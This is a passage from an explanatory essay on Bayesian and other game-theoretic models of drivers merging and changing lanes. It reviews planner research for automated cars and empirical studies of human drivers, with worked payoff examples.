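They measured fuel use, discomfort, the smallest gap between cars and the share of lane changes completed. When they combined the figures for both cars, none of these measures was best when the drivers knew each other's types. For a move from a 60 km/h lane to a 40 km/h lane, fuel use, comfort and gaps were all best when the lane changer assumed the worst of the follower.

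A lane changer who expects an aggressive follower mostly stays in his lane, where his car uses little fuel and keeps its distance, so this result does not show that ignorance improves driving. Expecting an aggressive follower also produced the fewest completed lane changes in this scenario. The other four assumptions, including full knowledge, did not differ significantly from one another. The drivers in the game were maximising space and safety, not fuel economy, so knowing the other driver's type could have helped them by their own standards without improving these measures.

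The cars replanned as they moved, but the assumptions about attitude stayed fixed, so a lane changer who took the follower for a cautious driver continued to do so however the follower behaved. In a simplified analysis, Liu, Masoud and Zhu found that the lane changer may not need to learn much about the follower. The lane changer's best decision is the same for all aggressive followers, although it can depend on how cautious a cautious follower is.

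### A planner that updates its beliefs

*Integrated Decision Making and Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Under Multimodal Uncertainties* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts a Bayesian game inside the control loop of an automated car. At each step the car solves the game, carries out the first part of its plan, observes what the other drivers do and updates its beliefs.

The types are decisions, such as speeding up or changing lanes, and each type has its own set of possible paths. Huang and colleagues assume that all the vehicles share the same beliefs about each vehicle's type because they can all see the same past movements. This gives drivers who have just met a common prior. The assumption also requires drivers to interpret those movements in the same way, but two drivers can watch the same car brake and interpret it differently.

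The automated car chooses its own type, whereas Harsanyi's players discover theirs. It calculates which of its possible types would bring the highest expected payoff and adopts that one. It still has to model the types it rejects, because the other drivers do not know which it chose. When it plans to turn left, for example, it has to account for how they would act if they thought it might go straight.

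#### Equilibrium by repeated regret

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is hard to compute for several cars with several types each, so Huang and colleagues look for a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium instead. In this setup, a hypothetical mediator draws a plan for every driver at once from a known distribution. The distribution is an equilibrium if no driver of any type would do better, on average, by committing to a different plan before learning the one drawn for him.

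For example, the two drivers at the narrow gap could toss a coin. If it lands heads, the first driver goes and the second yields; if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Neither driver gains by ignoring the coin if the other follows it. A driver who follows it gets *t* half the time and 0 otherwise. If he always went, he would still get *t* half the time but would lose 1 the other half, and if he always yielded, he would get 0.

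The car finds such a distribution by no-regret learning. It plays the game against itself many times and records, for each type, the regret of each action, which is how much better that action would have done than the one it took. In later rounds it chooses actions in proportion to their total regret, ignoring negative totals.

In the first round of a simplified merge game, the merging driver merges, the other car holds its speed, and he gets −6. Waiting would have given him 0, so waiting has a regret of 6. He therefore waits in the second round, but the other car yields, and merging would have given him 3. His total regrets are now 6 for waiting and 3 for merging, so in the third round he waits with probability 2/3 and merges with probability 1/3. Huang and colleagues prove that, in their version, the frequencies of the plans played converge to a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium as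 the number of rounds grows.

There is no mediator on the road, so each car in the simulations takes the plan that is most likely for itself. Huang and colleagues call this an approximation, and it can lose the coordination that the mediator provided. If the coin comes up heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely plans are "go" for the first driver and "yield" for the second, which are compatible. But with a fair coin, each driver is equally likely to go or yield, so he can't choose between them from his own probabilities alone.

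#### The ramp-merging test

In one simulated test, the automated car joins a two-lane road from a ramp. One human-driven car is already in the lane it is joining, and another is trying to enter the same lane from the far side. All three start at 7 metres per second. An aggressive driver aims for a speed of 7, 8, 10 or 12 metres per second, and a conservative one for 6, 4, 2 or 0.

The automated car begins by assigning equal probability to the two types and slows down while it is unsure. Once it has identified the rear driver as conservative, it speeds up and enters the gap between the two cars. If the rear driver is aggressive, the automated car brakes further and merges behind both. In simulations, it did this correctly in all four arrangements of positions and types.

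Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that solved a game of complete information, without types. In one arrangement, it predicted that a car 2 metres behind its own would let it in. That car's driver was aggressive and accelerated, and the two cars collided. Huang and colleagues call this planner's collision rate in the ramp test unacceptable.

The test makes learning easy, though. Each simulated driver's type is fixed for the whole encounter, and the speeds of the two types do not overlap, so a driver who drops to 5 metres per second practically reveals his type. The simulated drivers also choose their paths by solving the same kind of game as the automated car, so the car's model of them is more accurate than it could be for people. The comparison shows that ignoring types is dangerous when drivers differ in type, but a simpler car that only watched for braking might also have done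 well.

### Testing a driver's reaction

The merging driver can also edge towards the lane, which forces a reaction from a following driver who would otherwise have shown nothing. Suppose that 95 per cent of courteous drivers then slow, but only 15 per cent of aggressive ones. The expected payoff from merging when the other car slows is 0.57 × 3 − 0.06 × 6 = 1.35, compared with 0.72 for watching. Edging over is therefore better unless it adds more than 0.63 in risk or annoyance.

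Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed an automated car that plans such tests. They measure its uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all types seem equally likely and zero when one is certain:

*H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(*φ*) log *b*(*φ*)

Here *b*(*φ*) is the probability the car gives to type *φ*. The car predicts how each type of driver would react to each movement it might make, and looks for the movements it expects to lower the entropy most. It also adds its ordinary driving goals to this objective, multiplied by a weight, so that it keeps avoiding collisions while it experiments.

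Entropy alone would be a poor measure of how useful an observation is, because an observation can reduce uncertainty without changing what the driver does. For example, when only 10 per cent of following drivers are aggressive, watching for a second lowers the merging driver's uncertainty about the follower's type, but he merges whatever he sees.

The hidden state in these experiments was whether the human driver was attentive or distracted. The car probed for this by nudging into the driver's lane on a motorway, braking in front of him, or creeping into an intersection. A distracted driver carries on as before, while an attentive one reacts. When the car nudges in, a timid attentive driver slows down and an aggressive one speeds up. In simulation, the car that probed formed more accurate beliefs in every scenario than one that only observed, which sometimes mistook distracted drivers for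 attentive ones. Sadigh and colleagues also tested the method on people in a driving simulator, some of whom were using mobile phones, and again found probing significantly more accurate.

Braking in front of another driver to test whether he is distracted is most dangerous if he is distracted. The weight given to ordinary driving goals has to prevent such dangerous tests, and Sadigh and colleagues chose that weight by experiment. They also say that more work is needed on whether people will accept being tested.

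Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023), in *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding*, give their car a similar option. Besides keeping its lane or changing it, the car can move to a line between the two lanes and see whether the other cars yield. Zhang and colleagues tested the planner in dense simulated traffic.

#### Models in which only one side reasons

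Sadigh and colleagues start from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which one decision-maker acts over time in a world that is only partly visible. The decision-maker weighs what each action achieves now against the information it will provide. The other driver is part of that world. He has a hidden type and a rule that determines how he reacts, but he does not think about what the car is trying to find out.

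In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the following driver considers how the automated car will react to whether they slow. This matters once drivers get used to being tested. Suppose courteous drivers in a hurry notice that the car gives up whenever they fail to slow, and half of those who used to slow stop doing so. Edging over is then worth 0.285 × 3 − 0.06 × 6, or about 0.5, instead of 1.35. The car would also overestimate the probability that a driver who did not slow was "aggressive", still putting it at 0.92 when the correct figure would be 0.52.

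For a single encounter with a driver who has never met such a car, the one-sided model may be good enough. It is also easier to specify, since the modeller needs to know the driver's reactions but not his beliefs. Large POMDPs are already too hard to solve exactly, as Sadigh and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues point out, and games in which both sides learn are harder still.

### Planning for what will become clear

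In *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023) simplify the problem by assuming that all uncertainty will end at a particular moment, which they call the branching time. The automated car follows one plan until then, and after that it has a separate plan for each type the other person may turn out to be.

In one example, a car approaches a pedestrian in the middle of the road who may go left or right. If both directions are equally likely, a car that acts on a single guess has a 50 per cent chance of being on a collision course. If the car's plan assumes that the pedestrian's direction will never become clear, it treats both sides of the road as blocked and brakes hard. The car can instead slow a little and keep both routes open if its plan assumes that the direction will soon be clear.

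The car minimises its average cost over the pedestrian's types, weighted by its beliefs, but must act the same way for every type until the branching time. It plays against a separate version of the pedestrian for each type, and each version responds only to the car's plan for that type. This is much like Selten's form of the Bayesian game, in which every type is a player. Only the car is uncertain, because the pedestrian knows his own intention and acts as if he knew the car's plan.

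Assuming that the other driver's type will become fully known can overstate the value of waiting. If the merging driver expected to know the type after one second, he would value watching at 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The signal in the example is worth only 0.72 to him. If the delay lowered his payoff by 1, he would choose to watch and lose 0.28 on average. Peters and colleagues reduce this problem by having the car replan continually, with updated beliefs and a new estimate of the branching time. But within each plan, the branching time does not depend on what the car does, so the car gains nothing by probing.

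Huang and colleagues object that contingency games plan only movements, not higher-level decisions, and that their asymmetric structure makes them hard to extend to many players. Later work has made some progress towards larger games. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) gives every road user a fixed set of possible intentions, and the automated car plans for all of them up to the branching time. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) considers games with multiple branches.

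### A type that is not on the list

All these methods choose among types that the modeller has listed. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each type by the probability of the new evidence given that type, so a type that starts with zero probability stays at zero. This is true of the updating formula used by Huang and colleagues and of any other direct application of the rule.

Suppose the merging driver considers only courteous and aggressive drivers, but the driver behind is looking at his phone. The car behind keeps a steady speed, so the merging driver becomes increasingly certain that its driver is aggressive. He may then sensibly wait. But if he believes that even aggressive drivers brake when a car is halfway into their lane, he may push in and cause a crash.

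A small starting probability is enough to avoid this, given time. Suppose "distracted" starts at 0.01 and "aggressive" at 0.4, and each half-second of perfectly steady speed is five times as likely from a distracted driver as from an aggressive one. After three such observations, "distracted" is about three times as likely as "aggressive". If "distracted" had started at 0.0001, the merging driver would need six observations, or 3 seconds, to think it more likely than "aggressive", and the slip road may have ended by then.

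The updated probabilities always add up to 1, so they do not show when the model is missing a type. Suppose the other car does something that has a probability of 0.01 for courteous drivers and 0.02 for aggressive ones. The merging driver's probability of "aggressive" then rises from 0.4 to 0.57, which looks like mild uncertainty between the two types, although the action was very unlikely for both. A planner can check for this by calculating the overall probability of the evidence, here 0.014, and becoming more cautious when it is very low.

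The merging driver can also be slow to notice that the following driver has changed his mind. After seeing him slow in five successive seconds, the merging driver puts the probability of an aggressive type at about 0.005. If the following driver then decides not to let him in, the merging driver must see four seconds without slowing before he again judges merging to be a mistake. A planner can shorten this delay by assuming that the driver's type has a small chance of changing at every step.

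### Too many combinations

Adding types makes it less likely that one is missing, but it also makes the game larger. With *k* types for each of *n* vehicles, there are *k*ⁿ combinations. The ramp test has three vehicles with two types each, so it has 8 combinations. Another test by Huang and colleagues models a left turn across traffic with three vehicles of four types each, which gives 64. Six such vehicles would have 4,096 combinations, and ten would have more than a million.

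The number of possible sequences of moves also grows exponentially with the number of stages planned. Huang and colleagues therefore sample combinations at random, plan only two stages ahead and record only the first. Using types can also reduce computation. Their planner ran faster than the one without types, mainly because it considered fewer actions for each type than the other planner did for each car.

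A car can store fewer probabilities if it treats each driver's type as independent of the others. For six vehicles with four types each, it needs 24 instead of 4,096. But it then learns nothing about one driver from another. If three drivers in a row refuse to yield, it might be rush hour, and the fourth is then more likely to refuse as well, but a car that assumes independence still uses its original prior for the fourth. Huang and colleagues list such correlations as future work.

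Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the growth by treating all the surrounding cars as one player with two actions, asserting themselves or yielding. They justify this by assuming that the automated car interacts directly with at most one other car in each simulated future, depending on the gap it chooses. This seems reasonable for a simple merge, but it fits less well when a second driver is aiming for the same gap from the far lane, as in the ramp test, because one driver may yield while the other does not.

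## Do real road users behave like players in a Bayesian game?

Describing drivers with a Bayesian game involves three claims:

- Drivers differ from one another in ways that last at least as long as the encounter.
- Each driver has beliefs about what type of driver the other is.
- Their actions are in equilibrium, so no type would gain by doing something else.

Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. A driver may have a consistent style without ever thinking about other drivers' styles, and two drivers who know nothing of each other's motives may coordinate perfectly because one of them is clearly ahead.

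The driving-style studies described earlier suggest that each driver has a usual style but does not always drive that way. Most of these studies measured drivers one at a time, so they do not show how much differences in style matter when two drivers want the same piece of road.

### Two people at one merge point

In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had nine pairs of people drive simulated cars towards a point where their lanes joined. Each person saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled only their own accelerator and brake. Neither had the right of way. The cars always started on a collision course, and the researchers told the drivers to keep their starting speed but avoid a collision. Each pair merged 110 times, ten times from each of 11 starting arrangements.

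The starting positions and speeds mostly decided who went first. One car had an advantage in ten of the arrangements. In five of these, the same side went first in every trial of every pair, apart from a few crashes, and in a sixth arrangement only one trial went the other way. When neither car had an advantage, each side went first about equally often.

The published regression shows how little the people mattered by comparison. Each extra metre by which the left driver would be ahead at the merge point multiplied his odds of going first by about 3.2. The odds in the two most different pairs differed by a factor of about 3.8, so that difference was worth only 1.2 metres of road. At equal speeds, the regression gives these chances that the left driver goes first:

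| Left driver's head start | Pair least favourable to him | Pair most favourable to him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24% | 54% |
| 4 metres | 97% | 99% |

Hidden types can therefore help explain the outcome when the start is balanced, but very little is left to explain when one car is almost a length ahead. This is a problem for studies that infer motives from outcomes. Siebinga and colleagues discuss one such study, which labelled drivers "rude" if they overtook a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed for it. By that rule, a polite driver who was already ahead would count as rude.

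Drivers differed more clearly in how much they did to avoid a crash. Some barely touched the pedals and left their partner to make room. In *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior*, the same researchers reproduced this by giving each simulated driver his own limit on acceptable collision risk. The simulated drivers crashed 29 times in 990 merges and left an average gap of 4.8 metres, while the real drivers crashed 28 times and left 4.5 metres. But each person met only one partner. Someone who had learned that his partner always brakes may have stopped braking himself, and the model would represent this as a high tolerance for risk.

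The model doesn't include beliefs about types. Its simulated drivers forecast where the other car will be and change their own plan if the risk of collision gets too high. If the other car speeds up, they predict it will be further ahead, without inferring whether its driver is impatient. The model shows that a good deal of merging behaviour can be explained without beliefs about types. It doesn't prove that people ignore motives, because the instructions gave both drivers the same aim and left little for either to wonder about.

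The evidence fits the third claim better in one respect. In most trials without a crash, one driver sped up and the other slowed down, often as soon as they gained control of their cars. The drivers seem to have agreed on who would go first just by looking at their starting positions. This works like the priority rule at the narrow gap.

However, the drivers chose a rate of acceleration, held it, and then changed it abruptly, rather than continually adjusting it to get the best possible result. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that people look for a plan that is good enough and keep to it until it stops working. That counts against models in which drivers optimise continuously. It is less of a problem for a one-shot game, which only has to predict who goes first, but such a game cannot describe what happens when the first plan fails.

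The experiment left out steering and traffic rules, and its view from above made speeds easier to judge than they are from a driver's seat.

### Stopping short and hesitating

In *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) started from five things that drivers and pedestrians are known to do when they meet. They built a series of models, adding one psychological theory at a time, to find out what was needed to reproduce all five.

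| Behaviour | What the successful models needed |
| --- | --- |
| Pedestrian hesitates before crossing in front of a yielding car | Payoffs half a second ahead |
| Pedestrian sets off before the yielding car has stopped | Payoffs half a second ahead |
| Driver brakes harder than necessary and stops short | Payoffs further ahead, and reasoning about how the pedestrian will respond |
| Driver speeds up when refusing to yield | The same |
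| Pedestrian hesitates before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding | Noisy perception, if the model is also to produce the other four |

A driver who stops short gives up a little speed now so that the pedestrian will cross sooner. This is a signal, much like the following driver's easing off early in the signalling game. A game in which both players choose once, at the same moment, cannot represent it because neither player moves after seeing the signal.

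The last row of the table depends on eyesight. Suppose a pedestrian needs 3.5 seconds to cross and a car is 4 seconds away. Crossing in time is worth 1 to him, getting caught in front of the car is worth −20, and waiting is worth 0. If he knows when the car will arrive, he crosses. If he can tell only that it is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 5 seconds away, crossing is worth (1 + 1 − 20) ÷ 3 = −6 on average, so he slows down and waits. He is as likely to overestimate the time he has as to underestimate it, but overestimating is far worse because he could get caught in front of the car.

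Two experiments supported the full model. In the first, 60 people made 7,200 decisions about crossing a simulated road. When a car yielded, they tended to cross either early or once it had almost stopped. Only models that combined noisy perception with evidence accumulation, in which a person gathers uncertain impressions until one option looks clearly better, predicted this pattern. In the second, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian 1,280 times. The model predicted how the starting positions and a zebra crossing would affect who went first, although Markkula and colleagues had not fitted it to these data.

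*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, 2022) uses evidence accumulation to explain how drivers decide whether to turn left across oncoming traffic. Drivers took longer to respond when the oncoming car was more seconds away, but not when it was a greater distance away. A payoff table can't account for this pattern because it doesn't predict how long drivers take to decide.

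The second claim gets some support here, because the successful model requires people to work out what the other person is likely to do and how their own movements will affect it. But the people in the model hold beliefs about who will go first in this encounter, not about whether the driver is courteous. Markkula and colleagues also accept that a quite different set of theories might explain the same behaviour. The simulated drivers sped up less than real drivers do when refusing to yield, and some versions of the model got stuck at a standstill.

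*Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* argues that understanding these interactions requires models that go beyond game theory and one-way influence. That seems to me too broad a criticism of game theory, since signalling games include both communication and mutual influence, but it is a fair criticism of one-shot models.

### Equilibrium with mistakes

Nobody expects drivers to pick the best action every time. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed the quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones and correctly allow for each other's mistakes. In the usual version, a player who gains Δ by choosing one of two actions over the other does so with probability

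1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−λΔ))

The number λ measures how closely a road user's choices follow the payoffs. If λ is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the choices approach a best response.

In the original merge game, a courteous driver gains 2 by yielding and an aggressive one gains 1 by holding his speed. With λ = 1, courteous drivers yield 88 per cent of the time and aggressive drivers hold 73 per cent of the time, so in 36 per cent of encounters the merging driver meets a car that holds its speed. Merging is then worth −0.28 on average, but the merging driver also makes mistakes, so he still merges 43 per cent of the time.

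This is also a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which each driver's payoffs include a random amount that only he knows, as in Harsanyi's explanation of mixed equilibria. But he draws a new amount each time, so it does not represent a driving style.

In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) tested a related idea on recordings of 3,913 road users and 43,765 decision points at a busy city intersection. In the best of the 25 models they compared, drivers chose manoeuvres according to a Nash equilibrium, with errors. For each manoeuvre another driver might make, they considered a typical path and the most extreme paths. However, how well the models did depended heavily on the situation.

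### 7,636 lane changes

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, applied quantal response equilibrium to the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo's automated cars recorded in several American cities. They found 7,636 lane changes with a visible car on either side of the gap. Both the lane changer and the follower were human drivers in 5,397. A human driver moved in front of a Waymo car in 1,706, and a Waymo car moved in front of a human driver in 533.

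They used *k*-means clustering to divide the lane changers into two groups by ten measures, such as how long the manoeuvre took and how sharply the car moved sideways. They called the gentler group "cooperative" and the other "defective". They divided the followers the same way, by four measures of speed and acceleration, and counted those who slowed down as cooperative. By these definitions, 58 per cent of human lane changers and 26 per cent of human followers cooperated, compared with 69 per cent of Waymo lane changers and 33 per cent of Waymo followers.

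Chung and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are open to interpretation and that they chose two groups mainly to match the literature on social dilemmas. The label for followers looks especially doubtful, because cooperative followers slowed by 5 metres per second on average, which fits a driver braking for a red light just as well as a courteous one.

#### Estimating the payoffs

Chung and colleagues next estimated what each combination of behaviours was worth to each driver. They made every payoff a weighted sum of 11 measurements from just before the lane change, such as speeds and gaps, except that the payoff was zero when both drivers defected. They then looked for the weights and values of λ that made the recorded behaviour most likely. Both drivers in the model know the same 11 measurements, so there are no hidden types, and the model's randomness represents everything that was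 not measured.

The model matched the totals closely, as a model with this many adjustable weights should. In test samples of 2,291 lane changes, it predicted 1,342 cooperative lane changers when there were 1,347, and 633 cooperative followers when there were 631. It did less well on individual encounters. The published figures imply that it predicted both drivers' behaviour correctly about 53 per cent of the time, whereas always guessing the most common combination would have been right in 40 per cent of cases.

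#### How many were social dilemmas?

In a social dilemma, two drivers each do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each still has a reason to defect. A driver may gain by exploiting a cooperative driver (greed), or may want to avoid being exploited (fear). A prisoner's dilemma involves both motives, a stag hunt only fear, and chicken only greed. Chung and colleagues also required that each driver prefer mutual cooperation to being exploited, and to an even chance of exploiting or being exploited.

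| Game, as the driver's payoffs define it | Lane changers | Followers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85 | 381 |
| Stag hunt | 180 | 413 |
| Chicken | 4 | 54 |
| All social dilemmas | 269 (about 4%) | 848 (about 11%) |

In only 33 of the 7,636 events was it a dilemma for both drivers.

These counts are less reliable than they look, because choices do not reveal everything about payoffs. For example, a lane changer might get 1 if both drivers cooperate, 2 if only he defects, −1 if only he cooperates and 0 if both defect, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Subtracting 2 from both of his payoffs when the follower cooperates leaves him with −1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for defecting alone. Mutual cooperation is now worse for him than mutual defection, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. He would still behave the same way, because the change affects both of his options equally.

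Chung and colleagues estimate payoffs only from choices, so they cannot distinguish these two cases. The 4 and 11 per cent figures therefore depend partly on how the fitting procedure filled in the missing information. So do the results of their simulations, in which drivers copied neighbours with higher payoffs and cooperation increased whatever the share of automated cars. The simulations also needed payoffs for encounters between two automated cars, which the data did not include.

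The recordings have problems as well. Chung and colleagues present their work mainly as a method because the Waymo dataset contains inaccuracies. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared the dataset with separate recordings from Phoenix and found that models fitted to the Waymo data alone may understate how varied and risky real driving is. Chung and colleagues' study also leaves out failed attempts to change lanes, which is where the least cooperative followers would appear. Waymo's 20-second recordings, like those in highD, are too short to show whether a driver who defected once would do so again.

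### When game models control the cars

A model that fits recorded choices may still drive badly. Solernou, Paschalidis and colleagues (2021), in *Performance comparison of lane-changing models for merging scenarios in traffic simulation*, let three game models control merging cars in a simulation and compared them with a rule from 1986 that simply waits for a safe gap. These are the average results for an hour of traffic on a road with a 40-metre acceleration lane:

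| Model | Merges, heavy traffic | Lane-change crashes, heavy traffic | Lane-change crashes, light traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe-gap rule | 1,737 | 0 | 0 |
| Game played once | 2,509 | 736 | 167 |
| Game repeated every 0.3 seconds | 2,540 | 715 | 185 |
| Game repeated every 0.5 seconds, with memory | 2,179 | 226 | 12 |

The safe-gap rule had an advantage because its designer built it to avoid collisions. Solernou and colleagues also made the test hard. Their cars accepted gaps of about half a second, and in the repeated games, a car that reached the end of the lane still intending to merge merged even if it was dangerous. On a simulated Californian motorway with a different layout, the game with memory had almost no crashes, but the other two still had many.

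Solernou and colleagues trace the crashes to specific omissions. Drivers who play only once cannot correct a bad decision, and the game repeated every 0.3 seconds does not account for the end of the lane. The game with memory does account for it, and its designers had fitted it to real traffic. Solernou and colleagues recommend putting strong safety limits around any such model.

The game repeated every 0.3 seconds originally came closest to a Bayesian game, because each driver had a hidden level of aggressiveness that the other driver estimated from his behaviour. Solernou and colleagues simplified this by letting drivers know each other's true aggressiveness. Misjudged types therefore did not cause the crashes, and the experiment does not show whether estimating types would have made the outcomes better or worse.

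### Three other explanations

In the single-track road game described earlier, most people followed neither of the equilibria the researchers had worked out. Behavioural economists have several explanations for such departures.

#### Limited depth of reasoning

In a level-*k* model, a level-0 driver does not think about other drivers' reasoning. A level-1 driver assumes everyone else is level 0, a level-2 driver assumes everyone else is level 1, and so on.

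This example uses the version of the merge game in which the following driver wants to hold his speed only if the other car waits. If level-0 drivers carry on as if the road were empty, a level-1 merging driver expects the other car to hold its speed, so he waits, while a level-1 following driver expects the other car to merge, so he yields. When these two meet, both give way. When two level-2 drivers meet, each expects the other to give way, so one merges while the other holds his speed, and they may crash.

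*A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (2021) compares a model in which every driver is level 1 with a form of Nash equilibrium. *Act to Reason* (2021) lets drivers change level during a merge, and cites earlier work in which fixed levels matched real traffic reasonably well. But at the intersection Sarkar and Czarnecki studied, an equilibrium model with errors fitted better than the level-*k* models.

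#### Cursed equilibrium

The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed cursed equilibrium in 2005 to describe people who underestimate how much the actions of others depend on what those others know.

Suppose a driver wants to move into a lane that is equally likely to be clear or blocked further ahead. Getting in is worth 4 to him if the lane is clear and −2 if it is blocked, and being refused is worth 0. The driver behind the gap can see further ahead. She lets him in 80 per cent of the time when the lane is blocked, since she is slowing anyway, but only 20 per cent of the time when it is clear. Trying to get in is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = −0.4, so he should stay in his lane.

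A fully cursed driver knows that followers let people in half the time overall, but doesn't realise that their choice is related to the state of the lane. He values the attempt at 0.5 × (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2) = 0.5 and tries to move over. When someone lets him in, he usually ends up in the queue.

#### Prospect theory

In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. If the merging driver gives losses twice the weight of gains, he values merging at 3(1 − *p*) − 12*p* = 3 − 15*p*, where *p* is the chance that the other car holds its speed. He then merges only if *p* is below 1/5, instead of 1/3.

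His reference point matters too. A driver who had counted on getting into the first gap may see waiting as a loss and take a risk he would otherwise refuse.

### Can every exception become a type?

A defender of Bayesian games can treat most of these departures as differences in type. The driver who gives losses double weight acts just like one whose payoff from a failed merge is −12. A level-1 driver is a type who believes that everyone else keeps going regardless of what others do, and a pedestrian's type can include his imprecise impression of the car's distance. The cursed driver also fits if the modeller gives him the false belief that followers let people in without regard to the lane ahead. Some of these beliefs would rule out a common prior, but Harsanyi's approach does not require one.

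A modeller who can add types freely can explain any observed behaviour. If 25 in 100 drivers hold their speed, he can say that 25 are aggressive. If 35 hold it the next day in the rain, he can add ten who dislike braking on a wet road. Both explanations fit the data, but neither would have predicted the number.

To test the types, the modeller has to estimate them in one situation and use them to predict behaviour in another. The merging experiment could provide such a test if each person met several partners, as Siebinga and colleagues suggest. A person's tolerance for risk, estimated with one partner, should then predict how that person behaves with the next. Markkula and colleagues' model passed a similar test when it predicted encounters they had not used to fit it.

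A weaker test is whether a model produces the right general pattern. In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, Yoo and Langari (2020) found that their simulated drivers had crashes and near misses in proportions similar to those in a large American study of everyday driving. They point out that this is not a true quantitative validation. They also acknowledge that the two dispositions in their model, aggressiveness and inattentiveness, can look alike in some situations, which is the identification problem described earlier.

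A car can also be designed to depend less on its model of people. In the single-track road game, Shapira and Azaria had only limited data on human players, and a program that used these data to maximise its own score did poorly. It scored better when it maximised a mixture of its own score and the human's. The weight on its own score was (1 − *r*) ÷ 2, where *r* is the correlation between the two players' scores in earlier games, so the two scores had equal weight when there was no correlation. Shapira and Azaria reasoned that people who depart from the model probably do so in ways that benefit themselves, and that a program that already takes their interests into account is better prepared for this.

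### Do people drive differently around automated cars?

Rahmati (2022) points out in *Modeling interactions in a collaborative connected automated transportation system* that most research on traffic that mixes human and automated cars assumes people drive the same way around both. If people drive differently around automated cars, a model fitted to encounters between people may fail when an automated car uses it.

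This can happen even if the drivers' types stay the same. Suppose 40 per cent of following drivers are aggressive and hold their speed only if they think the chance of a merge is below 1/2. These aggressive drivers believe that 60 per cent of human drivers would merge but only 20 per cent of automated cars would, so they yield to human drivers but not to automated cars. Recordings of human drivers would show every following driver yielding. An automated car that relied on these recordings would expect to gain 3 by merging, but would lose 0.6 on average.

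Several studies summarised by Chung and colleagues found that people drive differently around automated cars. In a field test with 18 people, drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones. In recorded traffic, people followed automated cars more closely and at a steadier distance. Both results could mean that people trust automated cars to behave predictably, or that they expect to be able to drive more aggressively around them without consequences.

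The counts published by Chung and colleagues also allow a comparison for lane changes. They give these shares of human drivers in the "cooperative" group:

| Human driver's role | Other car driven by a person | Other car automated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing lanes | 57% | 61% |
| Following | 25% | 32% |

People appear slightly more cooperative towards automated cars, but this may be because of how those cars drive. If a Waymo car moves over and then travels slowly, the driver behind has to brake and is therefore classed as cooperative. Chung and colleagues also estimated higher values of λ for people facing automated cars, and concluded that these people behaved more predictably. That comparison is uncertain, because doubling λ while halving all of a driver's payoffs leaves the probabilities unchanged.

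In another field experiment that Chung and colleagues describe, drivers changed how they followed an automated car only when they could recognise it by sight. Drivers might therefore react differently to two cars running the same software if only one looks automated.
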